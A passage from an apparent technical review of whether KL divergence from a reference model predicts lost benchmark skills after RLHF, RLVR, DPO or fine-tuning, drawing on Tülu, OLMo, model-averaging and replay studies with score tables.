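StarlingRM-34B was also the true reward in this study, as the 6-billion-parameter model was for Gao and colleagues. A policy trained directly on it can't overoptimise in their sense, because the proxy and the true reward are the same. That policy had the highest win rate of all, but its SuperNI score was half the SFT model's. Stopping at the peak of a true-reward curve therefore doesn't guarantee that other skills are intact.

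The rewards also produced very different benchmark losses at similar win rates. Adding relevance to a reward for length and variety left the win rate almost unchanged but raised the SuperNI score by 9.5 points. The full reward design had no measurable loss.

Kim and Seo did not match the runs for KL, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the reward determines the loss. A reward that grows without limit as responses get longer probably pushes a policy much further than one that levels off. ROUGE-L, like F1, penalises extra words, so a perfect five-word answer inside a 60-word response scores only about 15%. Much of the loss under the length rewards may therefore come from verbosity, which the full design discouraged on the kind of question in SuperNI.

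Randomly assigning question types gives a fairer comparison. This version differed from the full design in which questions earned a reward for length, but it used the same components on the same scale, so there is less reason to expect a different KL. It still lost 6.5 points on SuperNI.

### Tülu 2.5: one policy and several reward models

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest published comparison of how reward models affect benchmark scores. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI, produced the Tülu 2.5 models in this work. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2 that averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks in six categories. PPO raised the average to 62.2 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and the default β of 0.05, and to 62.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and a β of 0.0325.

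The team also tried β values from 0.01 to 0.05. As β decreased, the overall average dropped sharply with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up much better with the 70-billion-parameter one, for which the best β was lower. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with another model's, scores were highest at the lowest β. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising them harder also led GPT-4 to rate the responses higher. GSM8K scores fell as β decreased.

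Ivison and colleagues explain the difference between the reward models as Gao and colleagues would, by saying that a larger reward model is harder to exploit. But they report β for the sweep, not realised KL, and they did not rescale the rewards, although they note that reward models can have very different output ranges. If the larger model's scores were less spread out, the same β would have been a stronger penalty relative to the reward, and the policy would have moved less. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether the policy trained on the larger model moved in a better direction or only stayed closer to the reference policy.

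Changing the preference data gives a better indication. The team trained five reward models of the same size on different datasets and ran PPO against each at the default β:

| Preference data | MMLU | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | 55.1 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 92.6 | 57.3 |
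| Chatbot Arena | 55.2 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 79.4 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 54.9 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 55.2 | 51.2 | 45.6 | 60.1 | 92.6 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 62.2 |

Only the Chatbot Arena data, which consists of votes by visitors to a public website, caused a large loss of safety. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. Distance probably doesn't explain the loss, because this dataset was about a third the size of the others and the policy received about 320 updates instead of 950. DPO on the same data reduced the safety score further, to 67.3.

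The prompts can matter as much as the reward model. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the average from 61.3 to 65.8. When the team replaced part of the prompt set with mathematics and coding questions, the average fell to 58.9, and the reasoning score, which was 58.6 before PPO, fell to 40.6. The same change had made little difference to the 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model may have scored the unfamiliar prompts badly, or the policy may have moved too far from the reference. We would need the missing KL values to tell which.

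### A comparison at nearly equal KL

One of Ivison and colleagues' tests of their reward models comes close to the comparison that the weak form of the single-curve claim requires, although they used it for another purpose. They drew 16 responses to each benchmark question from the SFT model and let each of four reward models pick its favourite. As explained earlier, the KL of best-of-16 sampling is at most 1.8 nats, and close to that limit when responses are long and varied. The four selected policies were therefore at about the same distance from the reference:

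| Benchmark | SFT model | 13B, UltraFeedback | 13B, mixed data | 70B, UltraFeedback | 70B, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 19.3 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| IFEval | 43.4 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0 | 20.5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| XSTest (safety) | 85.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.6 |

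On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain at nearly equal KL ranged from half a point to more than ten. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of more than three points. But scores on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and HumanEval+ were higher with either of the larger reward models than with either of the smaller ones.

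This is good evidence that the change in a benchmark score depends on the reward as well as on KL. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, and the reward models here judged answers to the benchmark questions themselves. In RLHF, the reward applies to training prompts, and other skills change as a side effect of updating shared weights. Almost every score in the table also rose, so the differences are mostly in how much scores improved.

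### Three epochs of training

Ivison and colleagues also extended their best PPO run to three passes through the prompts, instead of the usual one. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving and MMLU scores stayed roughly flat. IFEval scores peaked after half a pass and then declined, and GSM8K scores peaked after one pass.

The missing KL doesn't matter here, because all the scores at any given step came from one model at one distance from the reference. Some scores were rising while others fell, so no single curve can describe them all, and the strong form of the claim is wrong for this run. An average score can still follow KL quite smoothly, but the shape of its curve depends on which tests it includes. If the team had tested only AlpacaEval 2, they would have concluded that three passes were better than one.

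### Tülu 3: average scores against realised KL

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against realised KL in *Tülu 3*. They trained models with 8 billion parameters by RLVR, using PPO and a reward of 10 for each correct answer. In the main sweeps, they trained on GSM8K problems with six values of the KL penalty coefficient β, from 0.1 down to 0.001. As β fell, the policy moved further from its starting model, and its average score across the benchmark suite usually fell too. The drop was significant at the largest distances, even though RLVR could improve GSM8K scores.

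Most of that extra movement did not raise the reward. By Dymetman's formula, a reward of 10 at a β of 0.1, the strongest penalty in the sweep, raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 100 at the optimum, so even that penalty allowed near-perfect accuracy. For a model that already solves 84% of problems, about what the finished Tülu 3 model scored on GSM8K before RLVR, the nearest policy that always succeeds is 0.17 nats away. Lambert and colleagues found that more KL did not necessarily bring more reward on GSM8K or MATH, a set of competition problems. Policies trained at lower β may have drifted in ways that did not affect the reward.

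The one exception to the pattern was a sweep that compared the plain reward with a version that added a reward model's score. In that sweep, the run with the largest KL had the highest average. Lambert and colleagues found that adding the score made the results noisier, especially the averages, and recommend against it. The exception is a single point and could be chance, but it appeared in the sweep that varied the reward, where the weak form of the single-curve claim would be most likely to fail.

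The KL needed to reach a given reward also depended on the starting model. At the same β, RLVR reached the same training reward from an SFT model as from a stronger DPO model, but it used more KL. A weaker model would be expected to need more, since a model that solves 60% of problems must move at least 0.51 nats to solve them all, three times the minimum for one that solves 84%. The run from the DPO model also usually did better on the test questions.

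Lambert and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for the final 8-billion-parameter model and picked the checkpoint with the best results on MATH and IFEval. RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 and the overall average from 64.4 to 64.8, while safety fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Other runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse elsewhere, so the team accepted smaller gains on the targeted benchmarks to keep a better average.

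### Newer open recipes

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies much the same recipe to the Allen Institute's own pretrained models. It plots KL, training reward and benchmark scores side by side for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In the 7-billion run, the benchmark average rose with the training reward. The scores before and after RLVR at all four sizes show where the gains and losses fell:

| Change in score from RLVR | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
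|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +9.3 | +2.5 | +5.1 | +1.9 |
| MATH | +6.6 | +2.2 | +4.0 | +2.9 |
| IFEval | +3.0 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| MMLU | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| DROP | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Safety | −2.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.0 |

The reward covered mathematics and following explicit instructions, and nearly all the gains were in those areas. General knowledge and reading comprehension barely changed, but safety fell at every model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the average stayed at 68.8 because gains elsewhere offset a six-point drop in safety. Training never rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, which may explain why safety fell. The two largest losses occurred in the two models trained with GRPO instead of PPO, so the algorithm could also have contributed.

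β would be a poor guide to these results. The 32-billion model had a β of 0.1, the strongest penalty in the family, and lost the most safety. For the 7-billion model, the text gives a β of 0.07 and the table of settings 0.05.

The institute kept a second set of tests out of development, which guards against choosing a recipe that happens to suit the main benchmarks. During RLVR, the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models each lost 0.4 to 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and gained 0.7 to 6.3 points on a new test of explicit instructions. The losses are tiny, but the changes again match what the training rewarded.

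*Olmo 3* (2025) removed the KL penalty and reports that this did not lead to overoptimisation or unstable training. The reward covered mathematics, code, explicit instructions and general chat, and another language model judged the chat. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning without the penalty raised 13 of 17 scores. IFEval rose by 12.3 points, MMLU by 3.0 and safety by 3.0. The largest falls were 3.0 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 2.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

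Safety fell under OLMo 2's narrow reward and rose under Olmo 3's broader one, even though Olmo 3 was trained without a KL penalty. The models and training data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a looser limit on distance must cause a greater loss of skill. The smaller falls in *Olmo 3* deserve little weight, because in another experiment that started from the DPO stage, 1,000 steps of the same kind of training raised GPQA by 1.6 points, whereas the final model had lost 2.4.

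### What distance and reward each contribute

The square-root relation for reward, ρσ √(2 KL), also applies to small changes in a benchmark score. Here σ is the spread of that score across the reference policy's responses, and ρ is the score's correlation with the change in each response's probability. KL limits how much the score can change. The reward, through its effect on ρ, determines whether the score rises or falls and how much of the possible change occurs.

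If a model answers a question correctly half the time, σ is 0.5. At a KL of 0.02 nats, accuracy falls by 10 points if training makes wrong answers more likely in the most damaging way (ρ = −1). This is also the limit in Luo and colleagues' bound. If ρ is −0.5, accuracy falls by 5 points. If the change is unrelated to correctness (ρ = 0), accuracy stays the same, and if ρ is positive, it rises.

This would explain why KL predicts forgetting well in some studies and badly in others. When every run learns the same task and the score is an average over several unrelated tests, ρ may vary little, so the points fall close to one curve. When the tasks or rewards differ, ρ differs too, and KL should predict forgetting less well, as Chen and colleagues found when they pooled three tasks. An important limit of the formula is that its KL is measured on the benchmark's questions, while RLHF studies usually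 measure KL on training prompts, and nobody has a good theory of how a change on one carries over to the other.

The strong form of the single-curve claim is therefore wrong, and the weak form probably is too. KL is still useful for comparing checkpoints within a run, or runs that share a reward and a starting model. A developer who sees a loss in such a comparison can reduce it by stopping earlier, but will usually give up some of the gain. A better reward can sometimes avoid this trade-off, as Kim and Seo's full design did on SuperNI.

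A direct test would train copies of one SFT model, each on a different reward, stop each run at the same KL, and compare the full set of benchmarks. Part of the answer may not require new training, because Ivison and colleagues have released their models. Anyone with enough computing power could sample responses from them, measure each model's missing KL from Tülu 2, and pair it with the model's benchmark scores.

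## Do methods that move equally far lose equally much?

Developers choose a training method as well as a reward. They can use PPO, DPO or repeated fine-tuning on the model's best samples, and can add replayed data, a penalty on weight changes or a final averaging step. If KL were all that mattered, as the single forgetting curve of Shenfeld and colleagues implies, any two methods that moved the model equally far from the reference policy would cause the same regressions.

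### What to hold equal

A direct test would compare benchmark scores at checkpoints where the two methods have the same realised KL. Researchers would save checkpoints throughout both runs and measure each one's KL from the same reference policy, using the same KL direction, unit and prompts.

The prompts matter more than one might expect. For small changes in the weights, Luo and colleagues use the approximation

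KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the vector of weight changes and F, the Fisher information matrix, gives the sensitivity of the model's outputs to each weight. F depends on the prompts. Imagine a model with two weights that matter equally on the training prompts, while only the second matters for translation. A method that moves the first weight and a method that moves the second by the same amount have the same KL on the training prompts, but only the second method affects translation.

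Luo and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It penalises movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that those weights tend to be the sensitive ones. Vision-language models of three sizes forgot less with this method than with several standard RL methods, and still learned the new tasks. But the comparison plots forgetting against learning, so it doesn't show whether the models also moved less.

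Most studies compare methods at equal reward or equal learning. This comparison is useful to developers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of KL. Suppose every method loses one benchmark point per nat, and method A needs 5 nats to reach a given reward while method B needs 10. At that reward, A has lost 5 points and B has lost 10, and KL explains the whole difference.

Comparing methods at equal β is worse, because it fixes neither the distance nor the reward. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen 1.5 7B by DPO with two optimisers, the standard AdamW and OnTIES, which trims each update and blends it with the weight changes that SFT had made to the pretrained model. The two gave similar results at a β of 0.1, but at lower values OnTIES kept a clearly higher average on 12 benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4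 grades a model's answers, the AdamW model had dropped to 6.25 at a β of 0.001, while the OnTIES model was still above 6.9, roughly the SFT model's score. Lu and colleagues don't give the KL for these runs, so OnTIES may have preserved more skill at the same distance, or it may have moved less because it discards part of every update.

### Model averaging

Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues compared many remedies on one model, OpenLLaMA-3B, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (EMNLP 2024). They chose this model partly because its pretraining data is public. They instruction-tuned it, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, mostly by rejection sampling. In each round, they sampled 32 responses from the model to each of 2,048 prompts and fine-tuned it on the best response to each prompt.

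Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation steadily got worse. Accuracy on common-sense and science questions first improved and then fell. Translation scores varied by roughly 25 BLEU points, while common-sense scores varied by only about one percentage point. The reading scores were low from the start, with F1 below 20, which suggests that the models often included the right answer but added extra words. Some of the decline in reading scores may therefore be a change in wording, as in InstructGPT.

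Lin and colleagues then tried to reduce the losses by stopping early, penalising changes in the weights, penalising changes in the output probabilities, or training with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the network and trains only those. They also tried *model averaging*, which needs no further training:

averaged weights = (1 − s) × weights before RLHF + s × weights after RLHF

All these methods reduced the alignment tax but gave up some reward. Model averaging had the best trade-off in nearly every comparison.

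For PPO, the team compared averaging with KL penalties (β) of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, using reading comprehension alone. A stronger penalty preserved some of the score, but averaging preserved more at the same reward. The range of penalties is narrow because, across more than 20 runs with β below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, often refusing prompts or leaving sentences unfinished. The experiment therefore shows that averaging beat a few workable settings of β, but it does not show how much KL those settings produced.

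All of these curves are plotted against reward, so averaging may have done better only because it reached a given reward at a smaller KL. The approximation above suggests how. Averaging half and half (s = 0.5) halves the weight change, which leaves about half the gain in reward and a quarter of the KL. Stopping halfway through training would give the same result if the weights moved steadily in a straight line, but training is noisy. Random steps partly cancel, so their contribution to KL grows in proportion to the number of steps and is half its final size halfway through a run. Averaging the finished model cuts that contribution to a quarter. The averaged model would then match the early-stopped one on reward at a lower KL, and Lin and colleagues' result would be consistent with the KL view.

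They argue that averaging helps because the models before and after RLHF rely on partly different features of the input, any of which can fail, and an averaged model can use both sets. This explanation does not involve distance. If it is right, the benefit should be largest where the old and new tasks have the most in common, which is probably in the early layers. They tested this by averaging one third of the layers at a time. Averaging only the early layers raised both the reward and the reading score, at least over part of the range, which a simple trade-off would not produce.

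This led them to use a different ratio for each third, chosen to maximise reward. They applied the method to two public 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO:

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
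| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which has about 800 prompts, so the differences in that row could easily be chance. Averaging recovered a little skill in both models with no clear drop in win rate. Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2. Under their formula, that would mean 20% of the new weights, but the rewards they plot suggest they mean 20% of the old ones.

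Lu and colleagues had less success with merging after training. In Qwen 1.5 7B, three ways of merging the SFT and DPO models changed the benchmark average by between −0.2 and +0.6 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 to 1.7. But DPO had already raised the benchmark average from 57.3 to 58.4, so there was little loss for merging to reverse.

### Replay and a KL penalty, alone and together

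Lin and colleagues also tested replay, adding between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suspect the sample of pretraining text was too small to cover every ability. The largest sample was 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion, or about 0.13%. (The paper gives 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. The second figure fits a sample of 400 million tokens, the size of the RLHF data.) The small sample can't be the whole explanation, since InstructGPT's pretraining mix was also tiny compared with GPT-3's training data and still recovered most of the lost translation score.

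Replay and a KL penalty could have the same effect, or each could protect something that the other misses. Matthew Riemer, Erik Miehling and colleagues tested them separately and together in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as composing headlines and simplifying text, with 1,000 examples of each. Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed text from an open collection of web pages. The penalty was a reverse KL on the training prompts.

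They measured forgetting as the average drop on the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues had used. Learning was the gain on the new tasks in BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a response with that of a model answer. The scores below are averages over the four model sizes, with one replayed text per training example where there was replay:

| β | Forgetting, no replay | Learning, no replay | Forgetting, replay | Learning, replay |
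|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

At a β of 0.001, replay cut forgetting by two thirds with almost no change in learning, so replay and the penalty evidently complement each other at this setting. At 0.01, the penalty alone had removed most of the forgetting, so replay could add little. Increasing replay from three texts per example to seven at a β of 0.001 did not reduce forgetting further, and both amounts left 2.0 points.

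The second column is evidence against the view that no KL budget protects skills the training prompts don't cover. Writing headlines has little to do with programming or exam questions, yet a penalty measured on the headline prompts reduced the average loss on those benchmarks from 15.4 points to 1.2. It also reduced learning moderately, from 2.5 to 1.8. InstructGPT's sweep found no comparable setting, but its penalty was used in a different kind of training.

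With neither remedy, forgetting rose with model size, from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest. That loss left the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scoring slightly below the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. At a β of 0.01, no model lost more than 2.0 points, even without replay.

Riemer and colleagues report β but not the KL reached, so these results don't settle whether KL determines the loss. Two runs with the same β and similar learning lost 8.4 and 2.8 points. If both had also moved equally far on the writing prompts, they would be a clear counterexample to the forgetting curve. But replay may have kept the model closer to its starting point on those prompts too.

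There are also reasons to doubt that the numbers would carry over to RLHF. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse a model with only two kinds of output, old and new. Let w be the probability of the old kind. When SFT uses new examples alone and the two kinds don't overlap, the part of its loss that depends on w is

log [ 1 / (1 − w) ]

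The SFT loss is smallest at w = 0, where w is the weight on the old behaviour, so training to completion erases that behaviour. If a share λ of the training examples are replayed old ones, the minimum moves to w = λ.

In their version of reinforcement learning, the target already includes the old behaviour, so replay doesn't change the best policy. It only guards against batches that happen to contain no old outputs. If old outputs have a probability of 1%, 53% of 64-sample batches will contain none. On this analysis, replay should help RLHF less than it helps SFT.

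The theory doesn't establish this for real systems, though, because the target of ordinary RLHF covers only the training prompts, not all the old behaviour. The safer inference from Riemer and colleagues is that replay and a KL penalty can be worth combining, but the best β and the size of the benefit will have to be determined from RLHF runs.

### Attention heads and output KL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting, and that whether a model's internal circuits survive may matter more. A circuit here is a set of attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) that together produce a given behaviour.

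They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained that model with a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. To find the circuit in each model, they paired chemistry questions with altered versions, such as one with a different molecule. They replaced the activity of some heads with their activity on the altered question, and searched for a small set of heads that was enough to change the answer. They called a head vulnerable if it mattered less after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin.

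The RL model's circuit had more in common with the original than the SFT model's did. The last column gives the overlap one would expect if each circuit were a random selection of the model's 576 heads:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of original circuit kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 100% | – |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After SFT and RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

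Each circuit contains about half of all the heads, so two circuits would share many heads by chance. The RL model's overlap with the original circuit is 17 points above chance, while the SFT model's is only 6 points above. In the runs with the highest science scores, the gap widened during training. The SFT model kept 63.5% of the original circuit after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while the RL model went from 69.8% to 72.5%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how closely two searches on the same model would agree, so it is hard to judge how much of any difference is noise in the search.

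The paper briefly reports that the RL model kept more of its earlier skills than the SFT model despite a larger KL from the original. The two models were not matched for KL, and the paper gives neither the KL values nor the benchmark scores. Matching isn't strictly necessary if the model that moved further also lost less, because that ordering already contradicts a single curve in which skill loss rises with KL. But without the values, a reader can't tell whether the difference in KL was large or within the error of the estimate.

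Their KL also differs from the one in the forgetting law. It is a forward KL on prompts from the tests of earlier skills, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task. KL on the old prompts should, if anything, be the better guide to forgetting, since Luo and colleagues' bound applies to it directly. But the bound only limits how much accuracy a model can lose, and a model can have a large KL without losing any, for instance by rewording its answers.

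The circuits explain little about why other skills survived, because the team found them with chemistry questions, which are close to the new task, while the other skills were common sense, programming and following instructions. The study covers only one model and one training task, so it gives a reason to look beyond output KL but does not yet provide a better predictor.

### Comparisons at equal KL

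When researchers compare RLHF methods at equal KL, they usually want to see which gets more reward. Brown and colleagues trained models with PPO and with their algorithm, KLQ, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They varied the penalty coefficient to get a range of KL values from the SFT policy, then scored the models on held-out prompts. The two algorithms got very similar rewards at the same KL, and most of the differences looked like noise.

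*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found a different result with ABC, a method that spreads the reward for a response over its tokens. ABC earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL. The standard run's KL also rose too far and then came back down, which made a hook shape on the plot of reward against KL. A run like that can pass through the same KL twice with different rewards. KL from the reference policy evidently doesn't determine how well a policy does its training task, even within one run.

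Neither paper's comparison includes held-out benchmarks, so neither shows whether methods at the same KL lose equally much on them. KL doesn't determine the reward, so it would be surprising if it determined the scores on every other task, but this is an argument by analogy. The results on averaging, merging and replay show that some methods offer a better trade-off than others, but not that they do so at the same KL.

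Few experiments test this directly by plotting skill loss against realised KL for more than one method. Shenfeld and colleagues found roughly one curve for SFT and GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues found different patterns for GRPO and evolution strategies. In Chen and colleagues' results, KL distinguished GRPO from SFT and Self-SFT but was a poor guide to how those two ranked. These results make KL a useful first estimate of skill loss when methods move very different distances, but an unreliable one for choosing between methods that have moved about equally far.

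All of that direct evidence comes from small models and rewards that a program can check. Direct evidence is still missing for RLHF with a learned reward model, but getting it would take fairly little work. Brown and colleagues' design already produces pairs of models at the same KL, and running a standard set of benchmarks on each pair would show whether both models had lost the same skills.

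## How benchmarks can fall when measured KL is small

There are good theoretical reasons to doubt that a policy with a small KL divergence from its reference will score about the same as the reference on every benchmark, but there are few documented cases to test this on. Papers often call a run conservative because its KL penalty was strong, and they seldom report a small measured KL with a full set of scores. If skill loss follows KL even roughly, developers could skip most of the retesting for policies that have barely moved.

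### The Tülu 3 run with 70 billion parameters

In Tülu 3, the best-documented case, Lambert and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model by RLVR on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. To their surprise, the KL from the starting model stayed "well below 1" throughout (presumably in nats per response, as in their training objective). They think this was because the learning rate was a third of the one used for the 8-billion-parameter model. In early trials at a higher rate, KL could rise sharply and the average score dropped. The paper gives β as 0.7 in one place and 0.07 in another, but this matters little because we know roughly what KL the run reached.

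RLVR started from a DPO model, which was also the reference policy, so the KL and these changes in score cover the same stage of training:

| Benchmark | DPO model | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3 | 83.1 | −0.2 |
| PopQA | 46.3 | 46.5 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.9 | 67.6 | −0.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 81.8 | 82.0 | +0.2 |
| DROP | 74.1 | 74.3 | +0.2 |
| MATH | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 |
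| GSM8K | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.4 | 88.0 | −0.4 |
| IFEval | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.6 | 49.8 | +0.2 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 89.0 | 88.3 | −0.7 |

Four scores fell, three of them by trivial amounts. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the fall. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so its fall of 0.4 points is equivalent to less than one problem.

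Most of the fall in safety comes from a single test, XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The XSTest score fell from 94.9% to 92.4%, a difference of 11 prompts. If the two models' errors were independent, this would be about 1.5 standard errors. The table and the safety average together contain 17 separate scores, and chance alone would produce about two changes that large.

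But both models answered the same prompts, so the better test is to count how many answers became worse and how many became better. If 11 had become worse and none better, the probability of a split that uneven by chance would be about one in a thousand, whereas 30 worse and 19 better would be unremarkable. The published scores don't distinguish these possibilities, or show whether the model complied with more unsafe requests or refused more harmless ones.

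Lambert and colleagues also ran five tests that they had kept out of development. The score fell only on BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks, where the model solved two fewer of the 148 problems. None of the falls in this run clearly exceeds noise, so the run is better evidence that benchmark scores hardly change when KL is small than that they can fall.

Larger losses occurred one stage earlier, between the SFT model and the DPO model, when DROP fell by 3.1 points and the safety average by 5.4. On Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in text designed to defeat a model's safeguards, the refusal rate dropped from 93.7% to 69.0%. The finished model's safety average is 6.1 points below the SFT model's, and a reader might wrongly match that drop with the KL below 1, which does not cover the DPO stage.

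### Other candidates

Most other apparent cases involve a strong KL penalty or a KL figure given per token. *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can reach a target viewpoint by exploring, reports a success rate of 24.8% after SFT. GRPO lowered it to 15.0% with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05 and to 9.4% with 0.01. The paper calls the first setting its most KL-conservative, but β doesn't measure how far the policy moved. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that most of their fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, but this can add up to a large divergence over a full response.

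Chen and colleagues report the realised KL of their GRPO runs, but their example with a forward KL of 4.1 nats lost only 0.3 points. A convincing case would be a model with a measured KL well under one nat per response and a benchmark loss too large to be chance. The Tülu 3 run meets only the KL condition. The argument that a serious loss can occur at small measured KL therefore depends mostly on what the KL measurement leaves out.

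### What a small KL guarantees

Luo and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to prove their bound for old tasks. Applied to a benchmark, the bound limits the change in accuracy to √(KL / 2), with KL averaged over the benchmark's own prompts. Accuracy is the probability that a response is in the set of right answers. The probability of any set of responses can change by at most the total variation between the two policies, which Pinsker's inequality limits. Because total variation is symmetric, the limit holds for both forward and reverse KL, and the smaller of the two gives the tighter limit.

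The limit on how much a benchmark score can change is 10 points at a KL of 0.02 nats, 22 points at 0.1 and 50 points at 0.5. At 2 nats it reaches 100 points, so from there upwards it no longer constrains the score. Long responses reach 2 nats easily. Luo and colleagues let their models write up to 2,048 tokens, and at that length an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to just over 2 nats.

*TMS* (2026) proves a version of the bound that is twice as loose, √(2 × KL), and presents it as a reason why KL from the original model predicts forgetting. That theorem also averages KL over the held-out test prompts rather than the training prompts.

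The inequality also gives the minimum KL for a given drop in score. A drop of 2.5 points, as on XSTest, requires at least 0.00125 nats on the test's own prompts. A KL of 0.1 can therefore look negligible and still allow a regression that a developer would want to know about.

The guarantee also applies only to responses sampled from the policy. Many benchmarks, including all six of Tülu 3's safety tests, instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of beginning with a refusal and a 49% chance of beginning with an answer. Swapping those probabilities takes only 0.0008 nats, but it changes the greedy response from a refusal to an answer. On a test with many near-ties, the greedy score could change by more than the inequality allows, although these flips would mostly cancel out unless training pushed them in one direction.

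### A large change in a few prompts

KL is averaged over prompts, so even an accurate measurement can hide a large change on a small group of them. Suppose that one training prompt in 200 resembles a benchmark's questions, and that the policy has moved 20 nats on those prompts and nowhere else. The average KL is 20/200, or 0.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the change in accuracy at 2 nats, so it doesn't rule out a fall from 100% to zero on the affected prompts. Even then, accuracy over all the training prompts would fall by only half a percentage point.

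The problem would be hard to notice in the training log. With 64 prompts in a batch, 73% of batches would contain none of the affected prompts and have a measured KL of zero. A batch with one affected prompt would have a measured KL of about 0.3 nats, which is easy to mistake for estimation noise.

Real training rarely confines a change so completely to one type of prompt, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. But the example shows why a developer should measure KL separately for each type. Even then, KL measured on the training prompts can miss changes in skills that those prompts don't exercise. This may be one reason InstructGPT's reading scores did not fully recover even at 100 times the usual β.

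### Drift on earlier tasks

Luo and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that GRPO's penalty limits KL on the current task, but forgetting comes from changes in behaviour on earlier tasks. To test this, they trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on five tasks in a row: medical images, finding the shortest path through a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the model was less likely to have seen in pretraining, because familiar skills may be easier to keep. After each task, they retested the model on all the earlier ones.

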